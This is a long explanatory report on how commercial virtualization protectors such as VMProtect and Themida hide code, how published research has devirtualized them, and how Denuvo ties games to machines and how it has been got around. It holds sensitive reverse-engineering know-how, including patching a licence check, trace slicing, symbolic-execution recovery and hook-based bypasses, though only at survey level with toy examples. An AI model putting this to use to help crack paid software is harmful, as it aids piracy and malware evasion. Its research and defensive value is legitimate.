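# How long commercial software protectors resist cracking, and how the cost compares with reading trained neural networks

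## How does translating code for an invented processor hide it?

Software companies usually ship a program as a binary, the form that a processor executes, without the source code that people wrote. Binaries are tedious to read, but their instructions are publicly documented. Intel publishes the instructions for its x86 processors, and a disassembler (a tool that turns bytes back into named instructions) can list them in order. Virtualization-based protection replaces them with instructions that have no public documentation. A protector, a tool that transforms a finished program so that it still runs but resists reading or alteration, rewrites chosen functions for an invented processor and adds a software imitation of that processor to the program so that the rewritten code can run. *Loki* (Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues, 2022) reports that the commercial protectors Themida and VMProtect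 rely heavily on this method, as do most copy-protection schemes for games.

### One function, step by step

Suppose a program checks a licence with this function, whose body is three lines long:

```
int check(int x, int y) {
    int s = x + y;
    s = s ^ 6;
    return s == 14;
}
```

The sign ^ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever the bits differ. For x = 5 and y = 3 the sum is 8 (binary 1000), XOR with 6 (0110) gives 14 (1110), and the check passes. After compilation a disassembler shows roughly this:

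```
mov   eax, ecx     ; copy x
add   eax, edx     ; add y
xor   eax, 6
cmp   eax, 14
sete  al           ; 1 if equal, otherwise 0
movzx eax, al
ret
```

Someone with a little practice can read that in a minute and learn which inputs pass and which instruction to change so that every input passes.

The developer first marks the function to be protected. In *Chosen-Instruction Attack Against Commercial Code Virtualization Obfuscators*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2022) wrapped their test code in start and end markers that the protector recognises. In *VirtSC*, Ahmadvand, Below and colleagues (2019) built an academic protector whose users tag functions as sensitive.

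The protector then decodes the marked instructions and translates each into smaller operations of the invented processor. An instruction that touches memory typically becomes a load, a calculation and a store, as Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJia*, describe it. The invented processor in this example keeps its working numbers on a stack, a pile where each operation takes from the top and puts its result back. Six operations are enough, each with an arbitrary number, here in hexadecimal:

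| Bytes | Operation | Stack afterwards, for x = 5 and y = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A 00 | push input 0 (x) | 5 |
| 3A 01 | push input 1 (y) | 5, 3 |
| 07 | add the top two | 8 |
| 91 06 | push the constant 6 | 8, 6 |
| C4 | XOR the top two | 14 |
| 91 0E | push the constant 14 | 14, 14 |
| 5E | compare the top two | 1 |
| E2 | leave with the top value | |

Those twelve bytes are the bytecode. No real processor can run them, so the protector also generates an interpreter:

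```
entry:    save the real registers; pc = 0
loop:     op = bytecode[pc]            (fetch)
          look up the handler for op   (decode)
          jump to it                   (dispatch)
handler:  do one operation, move pc forward, go back to loop
exit:     restore the registers, return the result
```

A handler is a short piece of ordinary machine code that carries out one invented operation. In the definition of *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026), it takes its operands from the virtual context (the imitation's own stack and registers), performs the operation and writes the result back there. Last of all, the protector overwrites the original function with a stub. At the old address of `check` the disassembler now shows two instructions:

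```
push  offset data_17
jmp   vm_entry
```

After the jump, the disassembler shows the interpreter and a run of bytes that it can only list as data. The add handler still performs the addition, but it also performs every other addition in the protected code, and neither 6 nor 14 appears near it.

Real output is much bulkier. Li and colleagues found that VMProtect 3.5 turned the single instruction `add ax, 0x1` into three handlers, which load the register, decrypt the constant and do the addition. A tool that traces where the result came from also picks up thirteen irrelevant handlers, because they use the same decryption key. For Code Virtualizer, another commercial protector, Li and colleagues recorded an average of about 172,663 lines of execution trace per original instruction under the "tiger black" setting.

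The loop in the sketch is a weakness because every operation passes through one conspicuous spot. Newer protectors put a copy of the dispatch code at the end of each handler, where it works out the address of the next handler and jumps there. According to Zou and colleagues, VMProtect switched to this technique, called direct threading, between versions 2 and 3. Methods that look for a central routine then find none.

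Ahmadvand and colleagues take the opposite view of their own design, VirtSC. They offer threading, in which each handler jumps straight to the next, as a faster option that weakens the protection because the handlers line up in readable order. A large central switch, by contrast, gives symbolic execution (running code on algebraic unknowns instead of numbers) too many possible paths to follow. The two positions are probably compatible, because VirtSC fixes many of its jumps in advance, whereas VMProtect computes each next address from encrypted bytecode while the program runs. That computation likely hides the code more than the threading does.

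### A new processor for every build

The numbers 3A, 07 and C4 are arbitrary, so the protector can draw new ones each time it runs. A second build of the same program might come out as

`15 00 15 01 B8 4D 06 2F 4D 0E 90 73`

The constants 06 and 0E still show, and so do the repeated codes. Protectors therefore encrypt the bytecode as well. In a toy scheme, the protector XORs the first byte with a key, say 5C, and every later byte with the unencrypted byte before it:

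`49 15 15 14 B9 F5 4B 29 62 43 9E E3`

Now neither constant is visible, and nobody can decode a byte from the middle without first decoding or guessing its predecessor.

*Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) explains that the randomised instruction set has no manual and differs for each protected program so that attackers can reuse less of what they learn from one program on the next. VirtSC draws random 16-bit numbers, generates a separate interpreter for every function and discards the table after the build. *Code Renewability* goes further and describes a scheme that delivers a new interpreter and matching bytecode for each execution.

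Renumbering alone adds little protection, because if the underlying handlers stay the same, the analyst only has to relabel them. Li and colleagues stress that the translation rules and overall structure recur in every program from the same protector. Vendors respond by varying the machinery too. In *Inspecting Virtual Machine Diversification Inside Virtualization Obfuscation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined twelve variants from just three products: two from VMProtect, six from Code Virtualizer and four from Tigress, an academic protector.

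The translation rules matter more than the count of instructions. *OASIF* (2026) puts the invented instruction set at 138 entries for Code Virtualizer and Themida and 237 for VMProtect. In the first two products, one handler containing the matching real operation emulates each original instruction. VMProtect often composes several handlers instead. It has, for instance, no single handler for XOR and builds it from NOR and NAND. NOR gives a 1 only where both bits are 0, and one possible composition is

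a XOR b = NOR( NOR(a, b), NOR( NOR(a, a), NOR(b, b) ) )

In `check`, a is 8 and b is 6. In four bits, the three innermost NORs give 0001, 0111 and 1001. The NOR of the last two is 0000, and the outermost NOR combines that with 0001 to give 1110, which is 14 again. The bytecode now calls one NOR handler five times, and the only XOR instructions left in the program are in the decryption code.

### Layers on top

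Handlers do so little that they are easy to recognise without padding, so protectors add junk code, instructions that compute values nothing uses. Junk code hinders a human reader much more than an automated tool. Schloegel and colleagues found that handlers averaged 69 to 73 instructions in VMProtect and 219 to 243 in Themida. Dead-code elimination, a routine compiler clean-up that deletes unused results, removed 51 to 56 per cent of the instructions.

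An opaque predicate is a branch whose outcome the protector knows in advance but the analyst has to prove. For example, x(x + 1) is even for every whole number x, so a branch that tests whether it is even always goes the same way. A disassembler still shows both paths, and the protector can fill the one that never runs with plausible junk code. Protectors also add larger decoys. Li and colleagues describe fake dispatch loops and, in Code Virtualizer and Themida, fake copies of the code that saves and restores registers when execution enters or leaves the virtual machine.

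With nesting, the protector translates the interpreter itself into bytecode for a second invented processor, so an analyst has to understand the inner machine before the outer one. The security company ESET analyzed a multilayered machine of this sort in the Wslink malware on its research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2022). If each layer turns one instruction into a hundred, two layers turn it into ten thousand, which adds work for both the analyst and the processor.

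Encrypted bytecode has to be decrypted at some point as the program runs, and an analyst can then read it with a debugger, a tool for stopping a running program and inspecting its memory. Protectors therefore add checks that try to detect a debugger. These checks query the operating system or time a stretch of code that runs more slowly under a debugger, and they shut the program down if the result looks wrong. In Schloegel and colleagues' scheme, such checks are one of the things that can limit an attacker to reading the file without running it.

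Self-checksumming detects changes to a program's code. While the program runs, a guard computes a checksum over a region of code and compares it with a stored value. Ordinary guards check machine code, so the correct value exists only after compilation. Someone then has to patch it in, and any later obfuscation (rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand) makes it wrong. VirtSC avoids this by checking the bytecode, which is final before compilation. Its guards are invented instructions inside the bytecode of other functions, and they combine bytes with XOR, which is fast and common enough not to stand out.

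For the twelve encrypted bytes above, the total is 2F. Changing any single byte changes the total and makes the program abort. Two changes that cancel each other would go undetected, but the design allows for a stronger hash. In tests on 25 programs, with two checkers per function where enough functions existed, the guards covered a median of 89 per cent of instructions. They missed the rest because VirtSC does not let functions check each other in a circle, so at least one function always has nothing checking it.

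Mixed Boolean-arithmetic disguises the calculation inside a handler. It blends ordinary arithmetic with operations on bits, and its textbook identity is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

where AND gives a 1 only if both bits are 1. Take x = 5 (101) and y = 3 (011). XOR gives 110, or 6. AND gives 001, or 1. Then 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. The identity holds for all whole numbers because it is simply how one adds in binary by hand: XOR is the sum of each column without carries, AND marks the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves those carries one column to the left.

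A protector can apply such rules again to the result. Replacing x XOR y by (x OR y) − (x AND y) gives

((x OR y) − (x AND y)) + 2(x AND y)

which for 5 and 3 is 7 − 1 + 2, still 8. Loki, the research protector of Schloegel and colleagues, applies up to 20 to 30 rounds of this, drawing on a store of 843,467 expressions.

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic rewriting goes back to a 2006 paper by Zhou and colleagues. According to *Deobfuscation of Semi-Linear Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Expressions* (2024), it has held up well because tools for algebra cannot handle the bit operations and tools for Boolean logic cannot handle the arithmetic. Simplifying such expressions is also NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case, but this is a poor guide to how well any particular product resists analysis. Tigress used only 16 distinct expressions across 7,000 handlers, few enough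 for an analyst to undo each by hand. Newer tools simplify linear expressions efficiently, and the 2024 paper extends them to expressions with constants inside the bit operations. MBA-Blast, an earlier tool, could simplify only 0.5 per cent of Loki's expressions. In practice, the variety of the rewriting rules seems to matter more than the NP-hardness of the general problem.

### What the protector has to keep

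Under every layer, the virtualized program must stay equivalent to the original, so `check` must still return 1 for 5 and 3, and the right answer for every other pair. Li and colleagues observe that this differs from encryption, where the ciphertext should reveal nothing about the form of the plaintext. The program must also run on the customer's machine, so the interpreter and whatever it needs to decode the bytecode must be available there.

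*Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026) describes the meaningful instructions of such a program as fragmented across its handlers. In the example, the handlers contain the operations, the bytecode contains their order, and the opcode table and key connect the two. Any one of these is nearly useless alone, but together they fully determine what the function does. An analyst who reassembles them gets an equivalent function, though not necessarily the original instructions.

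Some attacks skip the reassembly and guess what a handler does from its inputs and outputs. For example, a heavily disguised add handler returns 4 for 2 and 2, 23 for 10 and 13, and 19 for 16 and 3. From these results, a program can guess that the handler adds its inputs.

Builders of protectors test extensively that translated programs behave like the originals. Zou and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly generated C++ programs, totalling 678,038 lines, through XuanJia, their January 2026 protector, and found identical behaviour before and after. XuanJia uses 155 handler templates to translate 385 encodings of x86 instructions. For any instruction outside that list, it leaves the invented processor, runs the instruction natively and then returns to the invented processor.

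A protected program must also keep working with the operating system, and XuanJia's main criticism of the commercial products is that they reveal information in doing so. When a C++ program hits an error, it can throw an exception, which sends control back through the calling functions until one of them handles the error. The operating system does part of this work, using tables written by the compiler that record where each function begins and ends, how much stack space it takes and which clean-up code to run. If the protector encrypted those tables in place, the program would crash.

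Zou and colleagues criticize Obsidium, a smaller commercial protector, for avoiding functions that may throw exceptions, and VMProtect and Code Virtualizer for leaving the exception-handling tables in plain form. An analyst can use those tables to rebuild a skeleton of the function even when its code is unreadable. The tables are informative enough that XuanJia itself uses them to find where the functions it protects end.

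XuanJia gives the operating system a valid but meaningless table that points into the virtual machine. Code there undoes the dummy steps, decrypts the real table and carries out the real clean-up as bytecode. IDA Pro, the standard commercial disassembler, reconstructed the error handling in programs protected by VMProtect and by XuanJia with this feature off, but failed when the feature was on. The feature added about 37 kilobytes to file size and, in the worst case tested, roughly 150 microseconds per exception. The result is convincing for one leak and one tool, but it does not measure how long the virtualized code itself would resist cracking.

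### The price in speed and size

Two teams timed commercial protectors on the same five cryptographic algorithms (AES, DES, MD5, RC4 and SHA-1). The figures are multiples of the unprotected program, from the lowest of the five to the highest:

| Protector | Slowdown, Schloegel and colleagues | Slowdown, Zou and colleagues | File size, Schloegel and colleagues | File size, Zou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
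| VMProtect, "Virtualization" | 1,321–2,524 | 6,696–19,120 | 21–44 | 142–188 |
| VMProtect, "Ultra" | 5,806–15,411 | 10,241–36,431 | 37–59 | 204–234 |
| Themida, two settings | 203–11,695 | | 38–85 | |
| Code Virtualizer, two settings | | 2,485–12,441 | | 39–82 |
| Tigress | 51–261 | 42–247 | 2–4 | 3–11 |
| Loki | 301–482 | | 18–51 | |
| XuanJia | | 121–337 | | 2–11 |

The columns differ widely. For MD5 under VMProtect's "Virtualization" setting, one team measured a 1,982-fold slowdown and the other a 19,120-fold slowdown. Different releases, compilers and machines may account for the gap, and only the order of magnitude deserves much trust. XuanJia is faster than the commercial tools partly because Zou and colleagues have not yet switched on the duplicated handlers and heavy arithmetic to which they attribute the commercial tools' slowdowns, as they acknowledge.

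File size is the lesser problem. The figures of Zou and colleagues imply that the unprotected test programs were only about 16 to 30 kilobytes, so even a 234-fold increase means about four megabytes, too little to notice in a modern game.

Virtualization also slows the program. If the protected code accounts for a share p of a program's running time, and protection slows that code by a factor s, the whole program takes 1 + p(s − 1) times as long. With s at 10,000, protecting code that takes up one ten-thousandth of the running time about doubles the program's total running time. Lighter interpreters reduce the slowdown but don't eliminate it. When Ahmadvand and colleagues virtualized every function in their test programs, running time rose by an average of 1,018 per cent with the central switch and 458 per cent with threading. Checksumming added about 43 percentage points to the threaded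 figure.

Because translated code runs much more slowly, developers protect a few functions and leave the rest in plain x86. Schloegel and colleagues tried this on the media player VLC, obfuscating only the routine that decrypts a DVD's keys. The routine's running time rose from 2,952 nanoseconds to 937,606, an increase of more than 300 times. It runs before playback begins, so the slowdown only made the player start about one millisecond later. The same slowdown in code that runs for every frame would make a film or game unwatchable or unplayable. The dispute over whether Denuvo, the protection for PC games, slows them down depends largely on which functions its customers choose to protect and how often those functions run.

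## How well have VMProtect and Themida held up against analysts?

Analysts have published working attacks on VMProtect since 2008, and its vendor was still releasing new versions in 2024. Most of the attacks recovered either a short function or a single execution of a longer one, from particular releases. Whether that counts as a defeat depends on the goal. A malware analyst may only need to learn which files a program deletes, whereas someone removing a licence check needs an altered program that still runs.

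Older protectors were easier to beat. They compressed or encrypted a program, which restored itself in memory when it started, so an analyst could wait for the original code to appear and copy it. Virtualized code never reappears in its original form, as the reverse engineer Rolf Rolles explains in *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (2009). It is usually easy to find, though, because developers virtualize only a few functions, and an analyst can often guess which parts of a program are sensitive enough to need it, such as its encryption routines.

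### Reading the interpreter by hand

Rolles began his public account of VMProtect in August 2008 with the blog post *VMProtect, Part 0*. He treated the protector as a compiler that turns x86 code into bytecode, and reasoned that a second compiler could turn the bytecode back into x86. Each build has its own bytecode, but all builds derive from a common template. An analyst can study the template by hand once and then write a tool that works out how a particular build differs from it.

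In files from the free demonstration version, the handlers were identical from build to build except for their numbering and the order in which registers were saved. The paid version also scattered junk instructions through the handlers, disguised constants differently in each build and sometimes stored the bytecode backwards. But the junk sat between the meaningful instructions without changing them, so a text search for the known sequence still identified each handler. The tool that did this took about 5,000 lines of C++, and translating the bytecode into a simpler intermediate language took another 1,000 lines of OCaml.

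Ordinary compiler optimizations then shrank the result. In one of Rolles's examples, sixteen statements push the stack pointer and the constants 4 and −88 onto a stack, pop them off again and add them up. Matching each pop with the push that supplied its value, and then substituting, leaves one statement:

```
esp = esp - 84
```

Rolles prints the fourteen original instructions next to a longer recovered listing, and the two are nearly the same. In one place, the original subtracts 88 from the stack pointer but the recovered code subtracts 84, probably because the simplification ignored an earlier push that had already moved the stack pointer by four bytes. A person reading the code would hardly notice the error, but a program rebuilt with it could crash.

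The Pwnie Awards, a security-research prize, credited the compiler with defeating several virtualizing protectors (*The 2008 Pwnie Winner For Most Innovative Research*, 2008). The 2009 paper demonstrates it only on VMProtect and gives no version number or success rate.

This approach is limited because the manual work covers only one family of interpreters. Themida already offered four template languages, and each would have needed its own study. The text search also fails if a vendor rewrites the meaningful instructions instead of padding them. Rolles foresaw this and suggested using algebra and a theorem prover to compare what handlers compute. Later tools use a method close to this.

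### Recording a run and cutting it down

A trace records every instruction the processor executed during one run, usually with the values in its registers. It mixes the interpreter's work with the original program's work, and the analyst has to separate them.

Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic reverse engineering of malware emulators*, automated much of what Rolles did by hand. Their system, Rotalumé, searched the trace for the memory that held the bytecode, then worked out the invented instruction set and reconstructed the paths the program had taken. It worked on VMProtect and Code Virtualizer, a product from Themida's maker. Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code*, report that it fell short on Themida, which also virtualizes the routine that unpacks the interpreter. Rotalumé recovered that routine's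 logic instead of the application's, so an analyst had to do the rest by hand.

The alternative is to ignore the interpreter and start from what the program does to the outside world. Coogan, Lu and Debray (2011), in *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software*, started from system calls, the requests by which a program opens files or sends data. Their tool walks backwards through the trace and keeps only the instructions that supplied the values in those requests. Take this invented trace:

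```
1   a = 5
2   k = k + 1
3   k = k - 1
4   b = 3
5   c = a + b
6   print c
```

Line 6 needs c, so line 5 stays. Line 5 needs a and b, so lines 1 and 4 stay too. Nothing needs k, so lines 2 and 3 are removed.

Code Virtualizer appears to exploit this. Coogan and colleagues suspected that it replaces constants with variables that it repeatedly changes and restores. If line 4 read b = k + 2, with k equal to 1, their tool would have to keep lines 2 and 3 and every earlier change to k. A factorial program of 92 executed instructions grew to 15,365 under VMProtect, and the tool cut those to 222, of which 54 matched the original. Under Code Virtualizer the program grew to 172,249, and the tool could only cut those to 48,720, with 56 matches. The match counts are generous because the comparison checked only the names of operations, not the values they worked on.

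The tool also typically fails when it cannot simplify expressions. On a program that computes MD5 checksums, the expressions kept growing until the tool ran out of memory and crashed, even when the program was unprotected. The researchers spent about an hour simplifying by hand before the analysis would finish.

Kalysch, Götzfried and Müller, in *VMAttack* (2017), reported cutting VMProtect traces by an average of 96.67 per cent when they combined the trace with an analysis of the file. Such percentages overstate the tools' success because the protected traces are so long to begin with. That cut would leave about 500 lines of the factorial trace, more than five times as many as before protection. VMAttack handles only stack-based interpreters such as VMProtect's.

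Yadegari and colleagues had gone further in 2015. They tracked the individual bits that came from a program's inputs forwards through the trace, followed the program's outputs backwards, and repeatedly simplified the code in between. From what remained, they built a control-flow graph, a map of a program's blocks of code and the jumps between them. To score its similarity to the original program's graph, they divided the number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other by the combined size of the two, then subtracted the result from one.

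For Themida, which no automatic method was previously known to handle, the average score rose from 8 per cent before the clean-up to 85 per cent after it. For VMProtect, it rose from 17 to 81 per cent, although one compression program reached only 46 per cent. The recording software crashed on two of the eleven programs protected with Themida. The largest trace, 56.6 million instructions, took 79 minutes to process.

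Nesting one invented processor inside another hardly helped the defence. Programs with two or three layers of interpretation, built with Code Virtualizer and another commercial protector, EXECryptor, still scored between 81 and 88 per cent. The traces were much longer, but the underlying flow from input to output stayed the same. Nested interpreters probably hinder a human reader, who has to understand each layer in turn, far more than they hindered this tool.

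But two programs with the same map can compute different things. In 2022, Li and colleagues tested whether the instructions recovered by the same tool computed what the originals had. Of 237 single instructions protected with VMProtect 3.5, the tool fully recovered 52 and partly recovered 13. In one failure, the virtualized code added two numbers that both happened to be 1 during the recording. A simplification rule replaced the addition with the constant 2, which was correct for that run but wrong for almost any other.

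A trace records only the branches that the program took. A program that deletes files on one date will look harmless if the analyst records it on another. Yadegari and colleagues used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations, to find inputs that would send the traced program down other paths. The solver often ran out of time or memory on raw traces but did better on simplified ones, so simplifying the first trace also helps an analyst find the next path.

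### Calculating with unknowns and recompiling

Symbolic execution avoids the mistaken constant by treating the inputs as unknowns. In the earlier `check` example, keeping x and y unknown reduces the eight bytecode operations to a test of whether (x + y) XOR 6 equals 14. The interpreter's steps for fetching and decrypting bytecode don't depend on x or y, so they reduce to constants and drop out of the formula. A compiler can then turn the remaining formula into ordinary machine code.

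Jonathan Salwan's *VMProtect devirtualization* describes how to do this with LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. The method first succeeded in 2016 against Tigress, the academic protector, and Salwan, Sébastien Bardin and Marie-Laure Potet published it in 2018. Tigress is a much easier target than commercial protectors, as its small set of disguised arithmetic expressions suggests, so the result may not apply to virtualization in general, although it is sometimes cited as if it did.

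Salwan makes more cautious claims in his later work on VMProtect. He rebuilds functions that consist of a single basic block, which is code that always runs straight through from top to bottom. He calls the approach experimental for anything larger, though he did rebuild samples with two blocks. For each additional branch, the analyst must find inputs for both sides and join the results, and a real licence check may contain dozens of branches.

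In the newest test on a commercial product, from May 2026, Kim, Lee and Cho tested their tool VMPredator on VMProtect 3.5.1 Ultimate (*A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*). VMPredator combines a trace with symbolic execution. Every handler has to store its result in the virtual machine's own stack or registers, so the tool looks for those stores. From each one, it goes back to the previous indirect jump, a jump whose destination the program calculates as it runs, and treats everything in between as one handler. It keeps only the formula for the stored value, which discards the junk and decryption code. It then runs the formulas in order and lists what each register and memory location holds at the end.

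VMPredator found 83 handlers in a program that only adds two numbers. In the larger tests, on twenty-instruction programs, a solver confirmed that the recovered formulas were equivalent to the original code in 1,048 of 1,051 cases. VMPredator took an average of 194 seconds on each of these programs. The formulas it recovered for the three-instruction programs were all correct.

In the three failures, formulas were nested more than six levels deep, and the tool replaced values with constants and lost the calculation. A tool from eleven years earlier made much the same mistake when it turned 1 + 1 into 2.

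Kim and colleagues also compared VMPredator with Salwan's tool on Salwan's six published samples. Both tools solved all six from Salwan's recordings. When Kim and colleagues protected the samples again with the threaded form of VMProtect, which has no central dispatch loop, VMPredator solved all six, but Salwan's tool ran out of time on two. They attribute the timeouts to the missing loop, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Salwan's tool handled the other four threaded samples. Both samples that timed out combined a branch with arithmetic.

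VMPredator's success rate of 99.7 per cent applies to programs of twenty instructions. The researchers left branch recovery and automatic detection of where virtualized code begins for future work, and they did not test the tool on Themida. VMPredator produced an average of 2,461 lines of intermediate output per program, or about 123 for each original instruction. Its final formulas are shorter, but it is unclear whether they would stay readable for a function of several hundred instructions.

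### Why these products have no single date of defeat

| Year | Attack | Product and version | What the analysts recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Rolles | VMProtect, demonstration and paid builds | Code close to the original x86 |
| 2009 | Sharif and colleagues | VMProtect, Code Virtualizer | The invented instruction set and the paths taken |
| 2011 | Coogan and colleagues | VMProtect, Code Virtualizer | 38 to 75 per cent of original instructions for VMProtect, 61 to 93 per cent for Code Virtualizer |
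| 2015 | Yadegari and colleagues | Themida, VMProtect, Code Virtualizer, EXECryptor | Control-flow graphs resembling the originals |
| 2017 | Kalysch and colleagues | VMProtect | A shortened trace |
| about 2022 | Salwan | VMProtect, version unknown | Working code for functions of one or two blocks |
| 2022 | Li and colleagues | VMProtect 2.13.8 and 3.5; Themida and Code Virtualizer 2.2.2 and 3.0.7; Obsidium 1.6.7 | 1,915 translation rules |
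| 2026 | Kim and colleagues | VMProtect 3.5.1 Ultimate | Exact formulas for programs of up to 20 instructions |

The targets in this table changed as much as the tools did. Between versions 2 and 3, for example, VMProtect switched to threading. Independent analysts have trouble keeping up. In 2021, when version 3.5 was already out, Back Engineering's *VMProtect 2* published tools for analysing version 2 without running the program.

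The best evidence on what a new version breaks comes from tests by Li and colleagues. They tested *VMHunt* (Xu, Ming and colleagues, 2018), which they regarded as the leading method against virtualized malware. It locates virtualized code by searching for the instructions that save and restore registers on entry and exit. VMProtect 3.5 disguises those instructions, and VMHunt recovered nothing. When Li and colleagues gave it the location of the virtualized code, it recovered all 237 instructions, so the new version had defeated its search for the code but not its analysis.

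Code Virtualizer's fake save-and-restore sequences misled VMHunt in another way. On its own, VMHunt fully recovered 14 of 138 instructions and missed the rest, but it recovered all 138 when given the right location. Giving the location to the tool of Yadegari and colleagues did not help. It still recovered only 52 of the 237 instructions under VMProtect, because its errors came from faulty simplification rules, which it applied after the search.

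Syntia, which tries to infer what a handler does from its inputs and outputs, failed for a different reason. VMProtect spreads a single XOR over several handlers, so correctly identifying one of them reveals a NAND but little about the whole operation. In a sample of 72 tests with the handlers already located, Syntia fully recovered four under VMProtect and none under Code Virtualizer.

To locate the code, Li and colleagues ran the protector on small programs they had written. Each program contained one instruction of interest between two "anchors", instructions that the protector cannot imitate. An example is `cpuid`, which asks the processor to identify itself. The protected program has to leave the virtual machine to run each anchor, so the anchors mark the boundaries of the code in between. The researchers called this a chosen-instruction attack, after the cryptographic attack in which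 someone studies a cipher by encrypting messages of their choice.

For VMProtect 3.5, the average trace for one instruction had 5,758 entries. The anchors narrowed that to 2,116, and simplification cut it to 28. For the "shark" machine in the newer Themida, the average trace had about 3.7 million entries, and still had about 3.7 million after the anchors were applied, but simplification cut it to 532. Li and colleagues did not run the full set of tests on some of Themida's heaviest machines, because processing a single trace from one of them took nearly nine hours.

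The translation rules that Li and colleagues extracted stay useful for longer than the search methods do. The newest versions of VMProtect, Themida and Code Virtualizer they tested reused rules from older versions. A vendor can change the entry sequence or the dispatch method fairly easily, but rewriting hundreds of translation rules risks introducing bugs into customers' programs. An analyst who already has the rules can therefore expect to reuse part of that work on a new version, but still has to find the code and undo whatever is specific to that build. Li and colleagues left unprotecting other people's programs to future work.

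Analysts can learn some things about a protected program without devirtualizing it, that is, without turning its bytecode back into readable code. Zou and colleagues point out that VMProtect and Code Virtualizer leave error-handling tables exposed, and that the free disassembler Ghidra can use these tables to mark which stretches of code they cover and where execution goes when an error occurs.

Resistance also depends on the protector's settings. In 2024 the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN examined malware from many families packed with Themida and VMProtect and found virtualization switched off in almost all of it. Unpacking such a sample defeats only the older kind of protection, in which the original code reappears in memory. An analyst who has "unpacked Themida" therefore can't necessarily read the bytecode that virtualization produces.

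Criminals who want virtualization still buy it. Li and colleagues examined 13,512 malware reports and found that nearly 99 per cent of the virtualized samples used commercial products. The only exception they knew of was the spyware FinFisher, which used a custom virtual processor with 34 handlers and a simple central loop. Analysts could read it efficiently. The security company Kaspersky later found that FinFisher had switched to VMProtect. Its developers had a strong interest in keeping their code unreadable, and they evidently thought VMProtect was worth using more than a decade after Rolles's attack.

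### The leaks of VMProtect

By late June 2024, the source code of VMProtect 3.5 and a copy of the 3.8 program had leaked, according to slides from a talk at Recon, a reverse-engineering conference. Version 3.8.8 was on sale at the time.

With source code of this kind, an analyst could directly read the handler templates, translation rules and methods for generating junk, which Rolles and Li and colleagues had to infer from finished programs. The source would not contain the random choices that VMProtect made for a particular customer's build, so the analyst would still have to extract those from the protected file. It would describe version 3.5, and later versions may differ. The speaker told the audience that they would most likely still be unable to crack real-world samples after the talk, depending on their time and the settings used.

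Published research shows little sign of a breakthrough since then. VMPredator still works from recorded runs and handles only short programs, protected with a version close to the leaked one. Private tools may be better than published ones, because anyone who sells cracks or game cheats has good reason to keep a working devirtualizer secret.

The leaked copy of version 3.8 may be more useful than the source code for studying newer releases, because a chosen-instruction attack needs only a working copy of the protector. The leak provides one for free, but anyone willing to buy a licence could already have had one.

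## How does Denuvo guard a game, and how have attackers got past it?

Denuvo Anti-Tamper protects PC games against copying. Its maker is a Salzburg company that the security firm Irdeto has owned since 2018. Attackers only need the game to start and keep running for someone who hasn't paid, so they don't need readable code. *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, published by Tom's Hardware in April 2026, distinguishes a crack, which alters the game's code to remove or disable the protection, from a bypass, which leaves the game mostly intact and gets around the protection from outside.

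### Tying a licence to one machine

Irdeto says little in public about how Denuvo works, so most public knowledge comes from people who took it apart. Maurice Heumann, who develops copy protection, published a study of the game Hogwarts Legacy in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, he found that Denuvo builds a fingerprint of the owner's computer and uses a ticket from Steam, the online shop, to prove that the owner bought the game. Heumann assumes that Steam's servers then check the ticket, but he could not observe that step. The cracker Empress, whom *Wired* profiled in 2021, said this process produces an authentication token that is unique to each copy and depends partly on the user's hardware.

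The licence terms for one Denuvo game on Steam are consistent with that account. They allow five devices in 24 hours. Under these terms, the same computer can count as a new device after a change of processor or motherboard, or a major system update.

Denuvo's breakdowns are also what one would expect from software that depends on a remote server and inspects the processor closely. In November 2021, several games stopped working, reportedly because a web domain that Denuvo owned had expired. That same month, some Denuvo games would not run on Intel's new Alder Lake processors, a problem Irdeto had fixed by January 2022.

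Empress also said that Denuvo is integrated with the game's own code, which makes it hard to cut out. No public source gives the exact scheme, but an invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a game uses the number 60 for the height of a jump, and the customer's computer has the fingerprint 173. The activation server calculates

173 XOR 60 = 145

and puts 145 in the token. The game file no longer contains 60. Whenever the character jumps, the game reads the hardware again and calculates

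173 XOR 145 = 60

On a computer with the fingerprint 90, the same token gives 203, and the character goes through the ceiling. A cracker has to discover that the right answer is 60, write it into the program, and do the same for every other number the protector has treated this way. Changing one instruction, which was enough to defeat the licence check at the start of this report, doesn't work here because there is no yes-or-no test to reverse.

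Virtualization then makes those places hard to find and read. According to Tom's Hardware, Denuvo gained a VMProtect layer in about 2018, a few months after Ubisoft wrapped Denuvo in VMProtect for Assassin's Creed Origins. Neither case shows whether current versions use VMProtect or a virtual processor that Denuvo designed itself.

Denuvo runs as an ordinary program. x86 processors have privilege levels called rings. Applications run in ring 3, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in ring 0. According to Tom's Hardware, Denuvo installs no drivers and stays in ring 3. This makes customers safer, because a fault in Denuvo cannot easily compromise the whole machine, but Denuvo must also rely on what the layers below it report about the hardware.

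### Removing the checks from one game

Heumann says he spent five months on Hogwarts Legacy, though the headline in Tom's Hardware says six months and 2,000 hooks. A hook diverts a program at a chosen point into code that the analyst has written. *Developer delves into Denuvo DRM to run Hogwarts Legacy*, by the journalist Maruccia, reports that Heumann wanted to understand the protection and that his test was whether the game would run on a second PC. Heumann left many details vague so that nobody could use his account as instructions for piracy.

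By the definitions above, his result falls between a crack and a bypass. He worked inside the game, as a cracker does, but hooks can leave the protected calculations intact and change only their inputs. In the jump example, that would mean finding each place where the game reads the fingerprint and substituting 173, without learning that the height was 60. So even someone who leaves most of the virtualized code unread may have to handle about 2,000 places in a single game. If they miss one, the game may run for hours before it fails.

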